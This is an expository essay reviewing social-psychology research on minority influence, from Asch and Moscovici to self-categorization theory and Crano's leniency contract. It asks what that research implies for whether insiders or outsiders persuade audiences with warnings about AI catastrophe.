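# In-group and out-group dissenters: who persuades a majority, and what it means for warnings about AI

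## What minority influence is and how it is measured

Minority influence is the change that a person or small faction causes in a larger group that rejects their view. Social psychologists have studied it in experiments since the late 1960s, and they have long asked whether members of the audience's own group and outsiders differ in their influence as dissenters. The question also applies to the debate over artificial intelligence, where an audience may respond differently to a machine learning researcher and a member of an outside community who both warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

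On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage of development that makes large models capable. In a letter, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Eight days later, the software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) began with this letter in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long and hostile history of the rationalist community. He argued that the community's alumni now want the public to trust them about AI. Although Coxon wrote as a researcher inside the industry, Duncan's argument about trust focused on the rationalist community.

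A machine learning insider is anyone the field recognises as a current or former machine learning researcher, whatever other communities they belong to. The outsiders who warn about AI are often rationalists or effective altruists. The rationalist community grew up around blogs on reasoning, chiefly LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and direct money and careers accordingly. The two communities overlap heavily, and both were early to take up the dangers of AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's later development.

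Some people belong to both the machine learning and AI safety communities. Richard Ngo, an example in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and wrote the introductory series that the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, recommends to newcomers. A machine learning audience might see him as a colleague or as a visitor from AI safety. Audiences do have some cues for telling the two groups apart. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which described a community with close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also suggests a difference in what the groups know. Most of its 111 respondents did not know basic AI safety terms, while the safety researchers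 among them were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning. The second finding is at most weak evidence, because only 9% of the respondents, about ten people, worked in safety.

An in-group minority is a dissenter whom the audience sees as one of "us" in a given situation, and an out-group minority is a dissenter whom it sees as one of "them". "Minority" here refers to opinion, not ethnicity. *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996) gives the usual experimental definition, in which minorities are few in number and argue against the norm. Many definitions add that they have no special competence or status, which distinguishes them from experts and political leaders. A machine learning researcher who warns about AI has that competence, and so fits the classic experiments less neatly than an amateur would.

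### From Asch's lines to Moscovici's slides

For decades, social psychologists assumed that majorities influenced minorities and not the reverse, as Prislin (2022) recounts in *Minority Influence*. The model case was Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch put one real participant in a room with six to eight confederates, who posed as participants and followed his instructions. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line, and the real participant spoke next to last. On the critical trials the confederates gave an obviously wrong answer, and the 123 real participants erred 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the procedure in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, about three quarters of Asch's participants conformed at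 least once, but roughly 68% of their answers on the critical trials were independent.

Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, wanted to know how a minority could influence a majority. A lone dissenter or a new school of thought can change opinions without numbers or authority; *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives Galileo and the suffragettes as examples. Asch had put the real participant in the minority, but Moscovici made the real participants the majority and had a few confederates give the wrong answers. He expected dissenters to influence others by being consistent, because people who hold to one position and refuse to compromise create a conflict that others have to resolve.

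In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux showed groups of six people a series of blue slides that differed only in brightness. Four of the six were real participants, and two were confederates. When the confederates called the slides green on every trial, 8.42% of the participants' answers were "green", compared with 0.25% in a control condition without confederates. When the confederates said "green" on only two thirds of the trials, the figure was 1.25%, which did not differ reliably from the control.

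The participants then individually took part in what they believed was an unrelated vision experiment. They named the colours of discs from the blue-green range, and those who had heard the consistent minority called some discs green that people usually see as closer to blue. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) report in *Studies in Social Influence* that this shift was greater among participants who had not gone along with the confederates in the group.

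Moscovici and Lage added a majority for comparison in 1976. Two consistent confederates facing four participants drew 10.07% green answers, against 1.22% in the control group. When four confederates said "green" every time in front of two participants, the figure was 40.16%. The majority drew far more open agreement, but on the later colour test only participants who had faced the consistent minority had a different threshold from the control group.

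Moscovici was not fully convinced by the disc results, because participants might simply have picked up the habit of saying "green". He and Personnaz therefore measured after-images, the colours people see on a white screen after a coloured slide is removed. Blue leaves a yellow-orange after-image and green a red-purple one, which the participants did not know. The experimenters told each participant that either 18.2% or 81.8% of earlier viewers had seen the blue slide as green, and a single confederate then repeatedly called it green. Hardly anyone agreed aloud in either condition. The reported after-images shifted towards red-purple only when the confederate represented the minority view, and they shifted further after she left the room. Moscovici and Personnaz called the effect "more suggestive than it is firmly established", and later replications did not confirm the difference between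 minorities and majorities.

In this research, a minority's consistency involves more than repeating one answer. Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974) had confederates answer "green" to bright slides and "green-blue" to dim ones, or the reverse. These confederates, whose pattern made them look observant, drew more green answers from the majority than others who said "green" throughout. In experiments with ecologist and antimilitarist texts, Gabriel Mugny kept the position constant and varied the tone. Minorities that sounded willing to concede a little won more open agreement than those that said they were "absolutely" in favour, but the two usually had about the same effect on views about related issues.

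### Conversion theory

Moscovici set out his explanation, conversion theory, in 1980. According to the theory, when other people contradict what someone sees or believes, that person wants to resolve the conflict. What they do next depends on who is contradicting them.

People who disagree with a majority assume that so many others must have good reasons for their answer. They compare their own answer with the group's and worry about why the two differ, without looking at the slide again. The easy way to resolve the conflict is to agree in public. Moscovici called this compliance, and it ends once the group has gone.

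People first assume that a dissenting minority is wrong. If the dissenters persist and seem confident, members of the majority start to wonder whether the claim has merit, and they examine the issue itself, an examination Moscovici calls validation. They still avoid agreeing aloud, because agreement would make them deviants too. But trying to see what the minority sees changes their later private judgments, often without their noticing. This private, indirect or delayed change is called conversion.

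Personnaz and Guillon tested the middle step in 1985 by recording discussions about abortion and playing them back to the participants, who reported what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, the critical thoughts of people facing a lone opponent focused more on the content of the argument, while people facing three opponents thought more about their relation to those opponents.

Validation also requires people to think the minority could be right. Mugny showed this in 1984 with a line-judging task like Asch's. Under ordinary instructions, the majority swayed people's open answers and the minority swayed their answers on the hidden measure. When he told participants that the lines were optical illusions and let them check with a ruler, the minority lost all its influence and the majority swayed both kinds of answer. Moscovici and Personnaz had similarly argued that the conflict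 is sharper when nobody can blame the dissent on bad motives or a physical handicap. They explained that earlier experiments had always used two confederates because participants could have dismissed one as an eccentric. An audience that already sees a speaker as part of a strange outside movement may dismiss the speaker in the same way before the speech begins.

The theory's account of majorities has held up less well than its account of minorities. Butera and colleagues report that a 1994 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, did not support the prediction that majorities produce only public compliance. Rival theorists such as Latané and Wolf explained majority and minority influence with a single process. In their model, influence grows with the number of people exerting it, though each extra person adds less than the one before, and a minority is weaker simply because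 it is smaller.

### Public or private, direct or indirect, immediate or delayed

Researchers can detect conversion only if they measure more than open agreement. Suppose a colleague argues at a staff meeting that the firm should stop flying people to conferences, and nearly everyone disagrees.

A public measure records what people say when others can hear or see them, as in a show of hands at the meeting, while a private measure records what they say unobserved, as in a secret ballot. A direct measure covers the issue the speaker argued about, such as staff views on conference flights, and an indirect measure covers a related issue the speaker never mentioned, such as whether the firm should replace its petrol cars. An immediate measure comes straight after the message, like a poll at the door as people leave, and a delayed measure comes later, like the same poll repeated after a month.

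A measure can be both private and direct, as with a secret ballot on conference flights. The difference between public and private matters less than Moscovici's account might suggest. *Minority Influence* (Wood et al., 1994), a meta-analysis of 97 experiments, found that minorities had most effect on measures that were both private and indirect. On direct measures, they did about equally well whether people answered in public or in private. Wood and colleagues concluded that people were not only hiding their agreement from others but also did not want to see themselves as siding with deviants. Majorities had more influence than minorities on direct measures, both public and private, but the two did not differ on indirect private measures.

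Researchers have used "indirect" to describe very different effects. Alvaro and Crano (2017), in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research*, list the colour of an after-image, a liking for contemporary music after a minority had praised hard rock, and the new solutions people find to a problem after hearing a dissenter. More recent researchers mostly mean a change of attitude on a related issue. In an example from Wood and colleagues, a speaker blames corporations for pollution. The researcher then asks listeners whether individuals are mainly responsible, and counts disagreement as a sign of influence.

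Researchers have measured delayed effects far less often. In a study of what people count as a drug, Tafani and colleagues still found a minority's indirect influence ten days later, but Prislin notes that most experimenters measure influence only once, after a single message. She also points out that when groups have to reach a joint decision, dissenters often do change opinions openly and on the very issue in dispute. The choice of measure also matters for warnings about AI, because a survey that asks people minutes after they read a warning whether they now fear an AI catastrophe is a direct and immediate measure, on which minorities usually do worst.

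### Separating the minority from the out-group

Moscovici's confederates differed from the real participants only in what they said about the slides. When researchers moved on to political opinions, the dissenters were feminists, ecologists or gay students, who held unusual views and also belonged to groups that most participants did not. Alvaro and Crano observe that much of the early research used "minority" and "out-group" as synonyms.

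Mugny and Pérez (1991) argue in *The social psychology of minority influence* that when someone breaks with a norm, the people who keep to it feel drawn together and begin to see the dissenter as one of "them". A minority thus tends to look like an out-group, or at least like the fringe of the in-group, as soon as it speaks up. But a researcher who doesn't separate a minority's size from its group membership cannot tell whether an audience rejected a feminist's argument because few people hold it or because the audience does not identify with feminists. Wood and colleagues report that when experimenters presented a minority as an unusual social group, participants agreed with it less on direct than on indirect measures. The gap disappeared when experimenters presented the minority only as a percentage, such as 18% of the population.

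Maass and Clark began to separate opinion from social identity in the early 1980s by studying double minorities, dissenters who differ from the audience in both. John Turner, whose self-categorization theory ties influence to people's sense of themselves as group members, had already predicted that in-group sources would persuade more than out-group ones. The prediction has some support for majorities. In a 2019 repetition of Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, included in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students conformed more to a majority from their own group.

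Robin Martin tested the idea with minority opinions in British secondary schools. He asked pupils aged fourteen and fifteen how large a grant older students should receive for staying on at school. A few weeks later the pupils read a text proposing nearly twice the sum each had named, a position that supposedly fewer than 10% of the population shared. Martin attributed the same text either to the pupils' own school or to another school with a poor reputation. In other versions he defined the groups by sex, or sorted pupils at random into supposed over- and underestimators. When pupils expected to discuss their answers with others, the in-group source was generally more influential.

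Pérez and Mugny (1987) found an in-group advantage on an issue related to the one being argued. They gave 165 Spanish schoolgirls, most of whom opposed abortion, a text in favour of it from a minority of either women or men. The women's text did not clearly change opinions on abortion, but it made readers more liberal about contraception, which the text never mentioned. The speaker's sex is relevant to abortion as well as to group membership, and Alvaro and Crano acknowledge that this leaves the results uncertain.

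Martin found an advantage in public answers on the disputed issue, while Pérez and Mugny found one on an issue nobody had argued about. These findings leave open how large the in-group advantage is, which measures show it, and whether an outsider ever does better. To study the same questions with warnings about AI, a researcher would have to keep the warning the same and change only whether the audience believes its author belongs to their group.

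## Why disagreement from one's own group carries weight

Turner expected an in-group advantage because he thought people doubt their opinions only when someone like them disagrees. His explanation, self-categorization theory, grew out of social identity theory, the idea that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to. Turner, Michael Hogg, Penelope Oakes, Stephen Reicher and Margaret Wetherell published the full theory in 1987, and Turner applied it to social influence in a 1991 book.

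Self-categorization means seeing oneself as a member of a group rather than as a separate individual. A woman may think of herself as a person with her own tastes, as a physicist, or as a human being, depending on the situation. When she thinks of herself as a physicist, she starts to see physicists, herself included, as interchangeable examples of the group, and she sees outsiders as similar to one another too. Turner called this depersonalization. She still has a sense of self, but she temporarily shares it with the group. People who identify strongly with a group make this shift more readily and follow the group's norms more closely.

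The topic of conversation also affects which group membership seems most relevant. *Selective Self-Categorization* (Wyer, 2010) gives the example of a professor talking to students. Being a professor matters much more when they discuss grading policy than when they discuss dog obedience.

### From disagreement to doubt

According to the theory, people expect to agree with those they see as similar to themselves, at least on matters related to what they share. Such agreement makes them more confident that they see things accurately. Disagreement makes them uncertain because they have no ready explanation for it, whereas they can attribute an outsider's disagreement to the difference between the groups.

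Suppose a football supporter is sure that her team deserved a penalty. A supporter of the other team says it was a dive, and she dismisses this because she expects him to side with his own team. Then a friend who has supported her team for twenty years also says it was a dive. She can't explain his opinion by loyalty to the other team, and she begins to wonder what she missed.

She can settle the doubt by persuading her friend, perhaps by showing him the replay again, or by moving towards his opinion. She can also decide that he was never a real supporter, since his disagreement no longer raises a doubt once she sees him as an outsider. Butera and colleagues point out that reclassifying someone in this way takes the place of influence.

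In Moscovici's conversion theory, people reconsider an issue because a strange and stubborn minority contradicts what everyone knows. David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, objected that this makes a minority's true influence depend on being essentially different from its audience. They argued that a source has deep and lasting influence when people see it as similar to themselves.

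The theory also reinterprets the classic experiments. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational influence, in which people accept what others say as evidence about reality, from normative influence, in which they go along to win approval or avoid disapproval. Psychologists usually treated group influence as normative. Turner argued that it is also informational, because group members trust one another to see the world as they do.

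Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, applies this to Asch's lines. The participants assumed that anyone with normal eyesight would see the lines as they did, so the relevant in-group was people with normal eyesight. When several such people gave an obviously wrong answer, it could perplex a participant, who might then doubt his own judgment as well as fear looking foolish. Turner classed Asch's confederates as a minority, because their answer departed from what people in general see. Moscovici's blue slides, the founding experiment on minority influence, can be read the same way. His groups first took a colour test that showed everyone had normal vision, so on Turner's view the two who kept calling the slides green were an in-group minority.

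### Does shared membership make the difference?

In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues repeated Asch's procedure with confederates from either the participants' own group or another one. Spears recounts that participants went along with the wrong answers more when the confederates were from their own group. They also reported more uncertainty after in-group confederates contradicted them, as the theory predicts. But when participants answered in private, the in-group's influence fell and the out-group's rose. Part of the in-group's advantage therefore came from answering in front of one's own group, the normative pressure that Deutsch and Gerard had described.

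A much weaker bond can also have an effect. Barnum and Markovsky (2007), in *Group Membership and Social Influence*, asked men to choose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, then told them that they belonged to the group that preferred Klee. Each man worked by computer with a partner who supposedly preferred either Klee or Kandinsky. In each of 25 trials, he judged which of two colours covered more of a rectangle, saw his partner's answer, and gave a final answer. The program simulated the partner, who disagreed at a rate fixed in advance. The coloured areas were too similar to tell which was larger, so nobody could be better at the task than anyone else. Participants deferred more often to a partner who supposedly shared their taste.

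Barnum and Markovsky explain this as a shortcut. People who don't know the answer take suggestions from in-group members because doing so has worked before. This claim is weaker than Turner's, since a person can follow such a rule without feeling that a fellow member's disagreement needs explaining.

Wyer found that the shortcut has limits. She gave 95 American undergraduates, all Democrats or Republicans, a message attributed to their own party or to the opposing one. Some messages argued for or against legal euthanasia, an issue clearly tied to party politics. Others argued for or against lengthening a college degree from four years to five, which has little to do with party. The students then rated their support on a scale from −3 to +3.

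The party a message came from made no difference on the length of a degree but a large difference on euthanasia. Students who read an argument in favour of euthanasia averaged 1.69 when it came from their own party and −0.88 when it came from the other. The effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 1.70. For an argument against euthanasia, the averages were 0.00 and 1.75 respectively, and *d* was 1.39. Each average comes from only about a dozen students, so the exact sizes are not very reliable.

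Every student read a message from one of the parties, so the figures cannot separate the influence of a student's own party from a reaction against the other. There is some sign that students reacted against the opposing party, since they were about as favourable to euthanasia after it had argued against it as after their own party had argued for it. They also rated their own party's euthanasia messages more highly and thought the party more knowledgeable and trustworthy, but these ratings did not account for the difference in their attitudes.

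Barnum and Markovsky found an in-group advantage, although shared taste in painting seems even less relevant to judging colours than party is to the length of a degree. Their instructions may explain this. They told participants that the experiment was about the relationship between artistic preference and decision making, which gave an admirer of Klee some reason to think that a fellow admirer would judge as he did.

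A dissenter also differs from Wyer's parties because listeners can't already know the dissenter's position as their group's own. Diane Mackie and colleagues, whose work Wyer reviews, concluded in 1992 that people who already know their group's position may simply adopt it. When they don't know it, they read the in-group's message closely, and strong arguments persuade them. If the same holds for dissent, people would read an in-group dissenter's message carefully because the dissenter belongs to their group, and whether it persuaded them would depend on how good the arguments were.

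### The 1996 studies

David and Turner tested both theories' predictions in two studies, each comparing majorities and minorities from the in-group and the out-group. The studies used participants' real group memberships, and the attitudes in question bore directly on those memberships. The first study compared what people said immediately with what they said after a delay, and the second compared public with private answers. Conversion theory predicts that a minority will do better on the delayed and private measures.

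In-group minorities had more influence on delayed and private answers than on immediate and public ones, while in-group majorities showed the reverse. David and Turner describe these differences as matters of degree. Participants moved away from out-group sources, whether majority or minority, to a more extreme version of their own group's position, and the shift was just as strong when they answered later or in private. If machine learning researchers reacted this way to people they saw as outsiders, a warning from those people would leave them less worried than before.

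The design does not fully support that conclusion. According to Butera and colleagues, the in-group's message agreed with what participants already thought, while the out-group's message conflicted with it. Participants may therefore have rejected the out-group because of what it argued. Robin Martin avoided this problem in his school experiments by attributing the same text to different groups. The in-group minority in David and Turner's studies also seems to have had an easier task than many dissenters, because it did not ask people to reverse their opinion. A machine learning researcher who tells unworried colleagues that their work could end in catastrophe is asking for a bigger change.

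### How a comparison decides who counts as "us"

People can change how they group each other. According to the principle of meta-contrast in self-categorization theory, they tend to see a set of individuals as a group when the differences among them are small compared with the differences between them and everyone else in view. The meta-contrast ratio is the average difference between people in different categories divided by the average difference between people in the same category. The higher the ratio, the better the grouping fits.

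Suppose three machine learning researchers rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, with invented ratings of 2 and 3 for two of them and 5 for a colleague who has been warning about catastrophe. If only these three are compared, the best division separates the colleague from the other two. Her rating differs from theirs by 3 and 2, an average of 2.5, and theirs differ from each other by 1, so the ratio of the difference between groups to the difference within them is 2.5. Grouping 3 and 5 against 2 gives a ratio of only 1.0.

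Now add two outsiders at 9 and 10. The colleague could go with the researchers or with the outsiders.

| People in view | Grouping | Average difference between groups | Average difference within groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and colleague | 2, 3 / 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| With the two outsiders | 2, 3, 5 / 9, 10 | 6.2 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| With the two outsiders | 2, 3 / 5, 9, 10 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 |

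Grouping her with the researchers now fits best, at 3.5 against 2.0, even though she was the odd one out before and nobody has changed their mind.

The outsiders help her only because her view is closer to the researchers' than to theirs. If she were at 7, the two figures would swap and she would fit better with the outsiders. This implies that outsiders with extreme views make a moderate insider look more like a member of the group, and make an insider who sounds like them look less like one.

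Turner and his colleagues also applied the ratio to individuals, dividing a person's average distance from outsiders by their average distance from the rest of their own group. In the example, the researcher at 3 scores 4.3, the researcher at 2 scores 3.75, and the colleague scores 1.8, which makes her the least typical member of the group. Barnum and Markovsky explain that people think in-group members more competent the more typical of the group they seem. The theory therefore gives an in-group dissenter more weight than an outsider but less than a conventional colleague.

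*A Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model Based on the Principle of Meta-Contrast* (Salzarulo, 2006) simulates people whose opinions change according to the meta-contrast principle. The simulated populations could end up in consensus, polarization or extremism, even when they started with no extremists. The model shows what the principle implies but does not test whether people follow it.

How well a grouping fits depends on more than distances on a scale, because, as Spears explains, people also expect groups to differ in stereotypical ways. In a 2007 experiment by Martin Lea and colleagues, a British man and woman and a Dutch man and woman discussed topics together. When they discussed whether British food is bad, the two nationalities moved apart, each towards its usual opinion. When they discussed whether there should be more sport on television, men and women moved apart instead. Each identity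 mattered only on the topic where people expected it to. Similarly, if machine learning researchers think of catastrophe as a rationalist topic, a colleague who raises it may sound like a rationalist to them, however moderate her views are.

### An extreme minority in two settings

In a follow-up, *Studies in self categorization and minority conversion* (1999), David and Turner presented feminists with a message from an extreme minority within feminism. One setting encouraged participants to see this minority as part of their own group, and the other as an out-group. The minority influenced participants only after a delay, and mainly in the setting where they could see its members as fellow feminists.

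Reviewers disagree about which comparison made the extreme minority seem like part of the in-group. Butera and colleagues write that it looked like an out-group when feminists were compared with each other, and like part of the in-group when they were compared with another group. Spears reports the reverse, calling the setting that brought the radicals into the feminist "sisterhood" intragroup and the one that made them an out-group intergroup. Butera and colleagues' description matches the meta-contrast principle, in which the presence of a more distant group makes a dissenter seem like part of the group again. Both accounts agree on the main result, that influence depended on whether participants saw the minority as part of their own group.

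This is better evidence for the theory than the 1996 studies, because the minority and its cause stayed the same while the setting changed. It also means that who counts as an insider can change with the setting. A machine learning audience might see the same researcher as a colleague or as an outsider, depending on who else it has in mind.

### What the theory does not explain

*Conformity to the descriptive norms* found that people's preferences moved towards an opposing group's choice, although self-categorization theory predicts that they will stick more closely to their own side to stay distinct. The study used real divisions in American life, such as political party and attitudes to feminism, gun control and religion. All participants were told that most of their own side favoured one option, and half were also told that the opposing side favoured the alternative. They learned only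 what other people chose and heard no arguments, so the result does not directly concern minorities, but it does count against the idea that people discount whatever outsiders think.

Butera and colleagues also object that out-group minorities sometimes convert people, occasionally more than in-group minorities do, and that the theory gives no reason why they should. Spears, who favours the theory, reads the reviews of this research as showing that out-group minorities tend to have less influence. They can both be right if in-group minorities have more influence on average but not in every case. Still, a theory that makes shared identity a condition of influence needs to explain the exceptions. Conversion theory can explain them more easily, because it requires only that people take the minority's claim seriously enough to examine the issue.

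A defender of the theory could reply that an outsider who persuades someone must have shared some wider identity with them. Spears imagines a person alone in a foreign forest who sees a rabbit bolt and becomes wary, and suggests that the two share an identity as prey for tigers. If even a rabbit can belong to the in-group, almost any case of influence will fit the theory after the fact. If a rationalist blogger persuaded a machine learning researcher, for instance, a defender could say that the researcher must have seen the blogger as a fellow programmer. Researchers can test the claim only if they establish who counts as "us" before they measure influence. David and Turner came close to this in their feminist study by deciding in advance which setting should make the minority look like part of the group.

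The timing of minority influence is harder to explain. According to the theory, people attend to in-group minorities, and this attention leads to private or delayed change. Butera and colleagues object that it is unclear why only minorities should show this pattern. An in-group majority also counts as "us", and disagreeing with most of one's own group should create more doubt than disagreeing with a few members, so the majority's influence should last. In the 1996 studies, however, the in-group majority influenced delayed and private answers less than immediate and public ones.

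In a chapter for Forgas and Williams's *Social Influence*, David and Turner attribute the delay to changes in social context. The invented example about worry over AI shows how this could work. When the colleague at 5 gives her warning, her listeners compare her with the others in the room, and she looks like an outsider. Some weeks later, after they come across people at 9 and 10, she looks like one of their own, and they give her argument more weight. A majority can't gain this way because its members saw it as "us" from the start.

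This answer does not fit the feminist study well. As Butera and colleagues describe it, participants showed no immediate change even in the setting that favoured the minority, which was meant to make the minority look like part of their group from the beginning. A later change of context therefore cannot explain the delay.

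## How the leniency contract gives in-group dissenters a hearing

William Crano, a social psychologist at Claremont Graduate University, explains the delay differently. He thinks a dissenter from the audience's own group first shifts people's opinions on related issues. Their opinion on the disputed issue may change later, because it no longer fits with the others. Crano developed this account with Eusebio Alvaro and other colleagues. It centres on the leniency contract, his term for a group's tacit practice of hearing its own dissenters politely on the understanding that the group will not change its mind.

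The leniency contract belongs to a broader theory, the context/comparison model, which also covers majorities. In this model the majority always defines the in-group, so only a minority can be either inside or outside it. The model therefore has no category for the out-group majorities in David and Turner's 1996 studies.

### What happens when a member dissents

Suppose again that someone at a staff meeting wants the firm to stop flying people to conferences. Her colleagues notice the proposal because they did not expect it from one of their own, and they tend to think about it. *A Recipe for Social Change* (Jung and Bramson, 2016) reports that people who read an in-group minority's message in a 1996 study by Alvaro and Crano thought about it carefully and remembered its content.

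The colleagues also judge, perhaps without realising it, whether the proposal threatens the group. The contract covers only dissent that leaves the group's existence, cohesion and core beliefs intact. A ban on conference flights threatens nothing essential to a software company, but at a travel agency it could look like an attack on the business. The colleagues there would probably argue back and think less of the speaker.

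If her colleagues see no threat, they still want to keep their opinion and to avoid humiliating or losing a member. Alvaro and Crano suggest that "live and let live" may describe the usual reaction. The colleagues let her speak, raise few objections and do not disparage her, and in return she accepts that she will not get her way. This eases her grievance somewhat and keeps the group together.

If the colleagues voted straight after the meeting, as many would oppose the ban as before. But they have taken in her arguments about emissions without rebutting them, and those arguments put pressure on related opinions. Some colleagues may now favour replacing the firm's petrol cars, which she never mentioned. If that shift is large enough, their opinion on flights starts to seem inconsistent with it, and a few may support the ban weeks later.

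The same speech could have less effect if an environmental campaigner from outside the firm gave it. The staff have no friendship or working relationship with the campaigner to preserve, so they can dismiss the argument without examining it.

### Why the pressure spreads

Crano and Alvaro explain the spread to related opinions by proposing that people store attitudes in an associative network, an idea borrowed from research on memory. Each attitude is a node, connected to others by links of varying strength. Thinking about one issue activates neighbouring issues through these links, much as hearing "doctor" makes "nurse" come to mind more easily. People do not control this process and need not know that a link exists.

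Crano and Alvaro also rely on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's 1991 theory of belief. Gilbert contrasted Descartes's view, that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it, with Spinoza's, that they believe a claim in the act of understanding it and need a separate effort to reject it. Crano and Alvaro side with Spinoza. If courtesy towards a fellow member stops listeners from making that effort, the claim stays in the network and affects the attitudes around it.

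It is still puzzling that listeners who have accepted the claim don't change their opinion on the disputed issue first. *Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000), a review of persuasion research, explains that people are less likely to notice they are siding with a deviant minority when they answer a question about a different issue, so the reluctance that Wood and colleagues described has less effect there.

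Crano and Alvaro describe the listeners' thinking as lenient and uncritical, but according to Jung and Bramson, the theory also holds that in-group minorities persuade only when their arguments are strong. These claims are hard to reconcile, because listeners who judged nothing would be equally open to weak arguments. Perhaps people think carefully enough to see whether the message is any good, but don't look for ways to refute it.

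Gabriel Mugny also thought of attitudes as connected, but he gave conflict the role that Crano gives leniency. He thought people struggle with the minority's claim until they work out the principle behind it, and then apply that principle elsewhere. A study by Mucchi Faina and Pagliaro, which Butera and colleagues describe, fits his account better than Crano's. University students considered a minority's proposal for a comprehensive final exam. Some listed good outcomes that might follow from meeting the minority, some listed bad ones, and others listed both. Those who listed both became more favourable to other measures that would make their courses harder, but not to the exam. They seem to have been influenced because they weighed the minority's merits and faults rather than just hearing it out politely.

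### The 1997 experiments

To separate leniency from deliberate reasoning, Alvaro and Crano (1997), in *Indirect Minority Influence*, looked for attitudes that go together without people realising it. In a preliminary study of 408 participants, they measured a set of attitudes and mapped them using multidimensional scaling, which places related items closer together. Attitudes to gay soldiers and to gun control correlated and lay close together on the map, but participants were unaware of the connection.

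In Study 1, 222 participants read a message in favour of banning gay soldiers. Alvaro and Crano attributed it to the majority, to an in-group minority or to an out-group minority. They expected participants to see their university as progressive and to disagree with the message, but not to regard the issue as central to the university's identity.

The results fit the pattern the leniency contract predicts. The message did not change opinions about gay soldiers, whatever source it was attributed to. But when it was attributed to the in-group minority, participants became less favourable to gun control, which it never mentioned. They also rated this minority more positively than the other sources and argued less strongly against its message.

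An argument for banning gay soldiers gives nobody a reason to oppose gun control, so participants cannot have reached that view by following the argument. If Crano and Alvaro are right, a dissenter can move opinions in a direction she has given no reasons for, and possibly one she would not want.

In Study 2, with 78 participants, Alvaro and Crano reversed the two issues. The message now concerned gun control, and the indirect change appeared in opinions about gay soldiers. This makes it unlikely that Study 1's result arose only because opinions about gun control are easier to change than opinions about gay soldiers, although the second sample was small.

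In Study 3, the 66 participants changed their opinion on the disputed issue when a majority argued for the change and their own group was under threat, but they did not change on the related issue. Butera and colleagues say this fits the context/comparison model. When an attitude is central to people's identity or affects their interests, group members are expected to conform, especially on matters of opinion, and the in-group majority has the most influence.

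However, in four experiments on American military policy, published in 1987, Diane Mackie found that majorities changed people's opinions on both the disputed issue and a related one, and that the changes lasted at least a week. This is evidence against the idea that only minorities have indirect and lasting effects. Martin and Hewstone later offered a way to reconcile such findings. They found that people thought harder about a majority's message when it argued for something they saw as bad for them personally, such as a single European currency. They thought harder about a minority's message when it argued for something they didn't see that way, such as voluntary euthanasia.

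Wood called the experiments by Crano and his colleagues "elegant" but warned that minorities often have no effect even on indirect measures. Researchers outside this tradition have had trouble finding the same pattern. Linne, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Lateral attitude change*, distinguish generalization, in which a changed attitude carries over to related issues, from displacement, in which only the related attitudes change. The leniency contract predicts that displacement happens first, an effect that Linne and colleagues call "elusive" in their subtitle.

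### Does the disputed opinion follow?

Crano and Chen tested the later step in 1998 by varying the strength of the arguments and measuring opinions again after a delay. When an in-group minority had made strong arguments, change on the related issue was associated with later change on the disputed one. Alvaro and Crano conclude that opinion on the disputed issue changes if the indirect change is large enough to unsettle the surrounding attitudes.

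The theory predicts Crano and Chen's result, but a correlation between the two changes does not establish that one caused the other. Participants who found the message more convincing than others did could have changed their views quickly on the related issue, where they risked little by agreeing, and changed them on the disputed issue later, once they had stopped thinking about who the message came from. Jung and Bramson, who favour the theory, write that the role of rebalancing "still remains a conjecture".

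Rebalancing also need not favour the dissenter. Someone who still opposes the flight ban but now wants to replace the petrol cars can restore consistency by supporting the ban or by going back to their old opinion about cars. The theory needs to specify when people will do each, and the size of the indirect shift only partly explains this.

Delayed change may also come from lost certainty rather than from changes in related attitudes. Tormala, DeSensi and Petty told undergraduates that either 86% or 14% of students supported a new university policy. The undergraduates agreed with the policy less when told that few others supported it. But they were also less certain of their opinion if they thought they had resisted only because the policy's supporters were a minority, and considered that a bad reason. These students were easier to persuade later. If minorities win people over this way, what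 looks like a delayed response to one message may really be a quick response to a later one.

Jung and Bramson used a simulation to ask whether indirect change and rebalancing could together spread a rare opinion through a society. They placed 1,600 simulated people on a grid and gave each two attitudes, represented as a colour and a shape. Each person's in-group was their eight nearest neighbours. People adopted the colour or shape of a neighbour who agreed with the local majority. When a neighbour with a minority attitude disagreed with them, they instead changed their other attitude, but only if the neighbour's own two attitudes matched. Finally, anyone whose attitudes did not match changed one of them at random.

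When the simulated people could also conform to majorities, the rare opinion died out unless they rebalanced their attitudes. With rebalancing, it sometimes took over the whole population, but this happened much less often when Jung and Bramson made people slightly less likely to check their own consistency.

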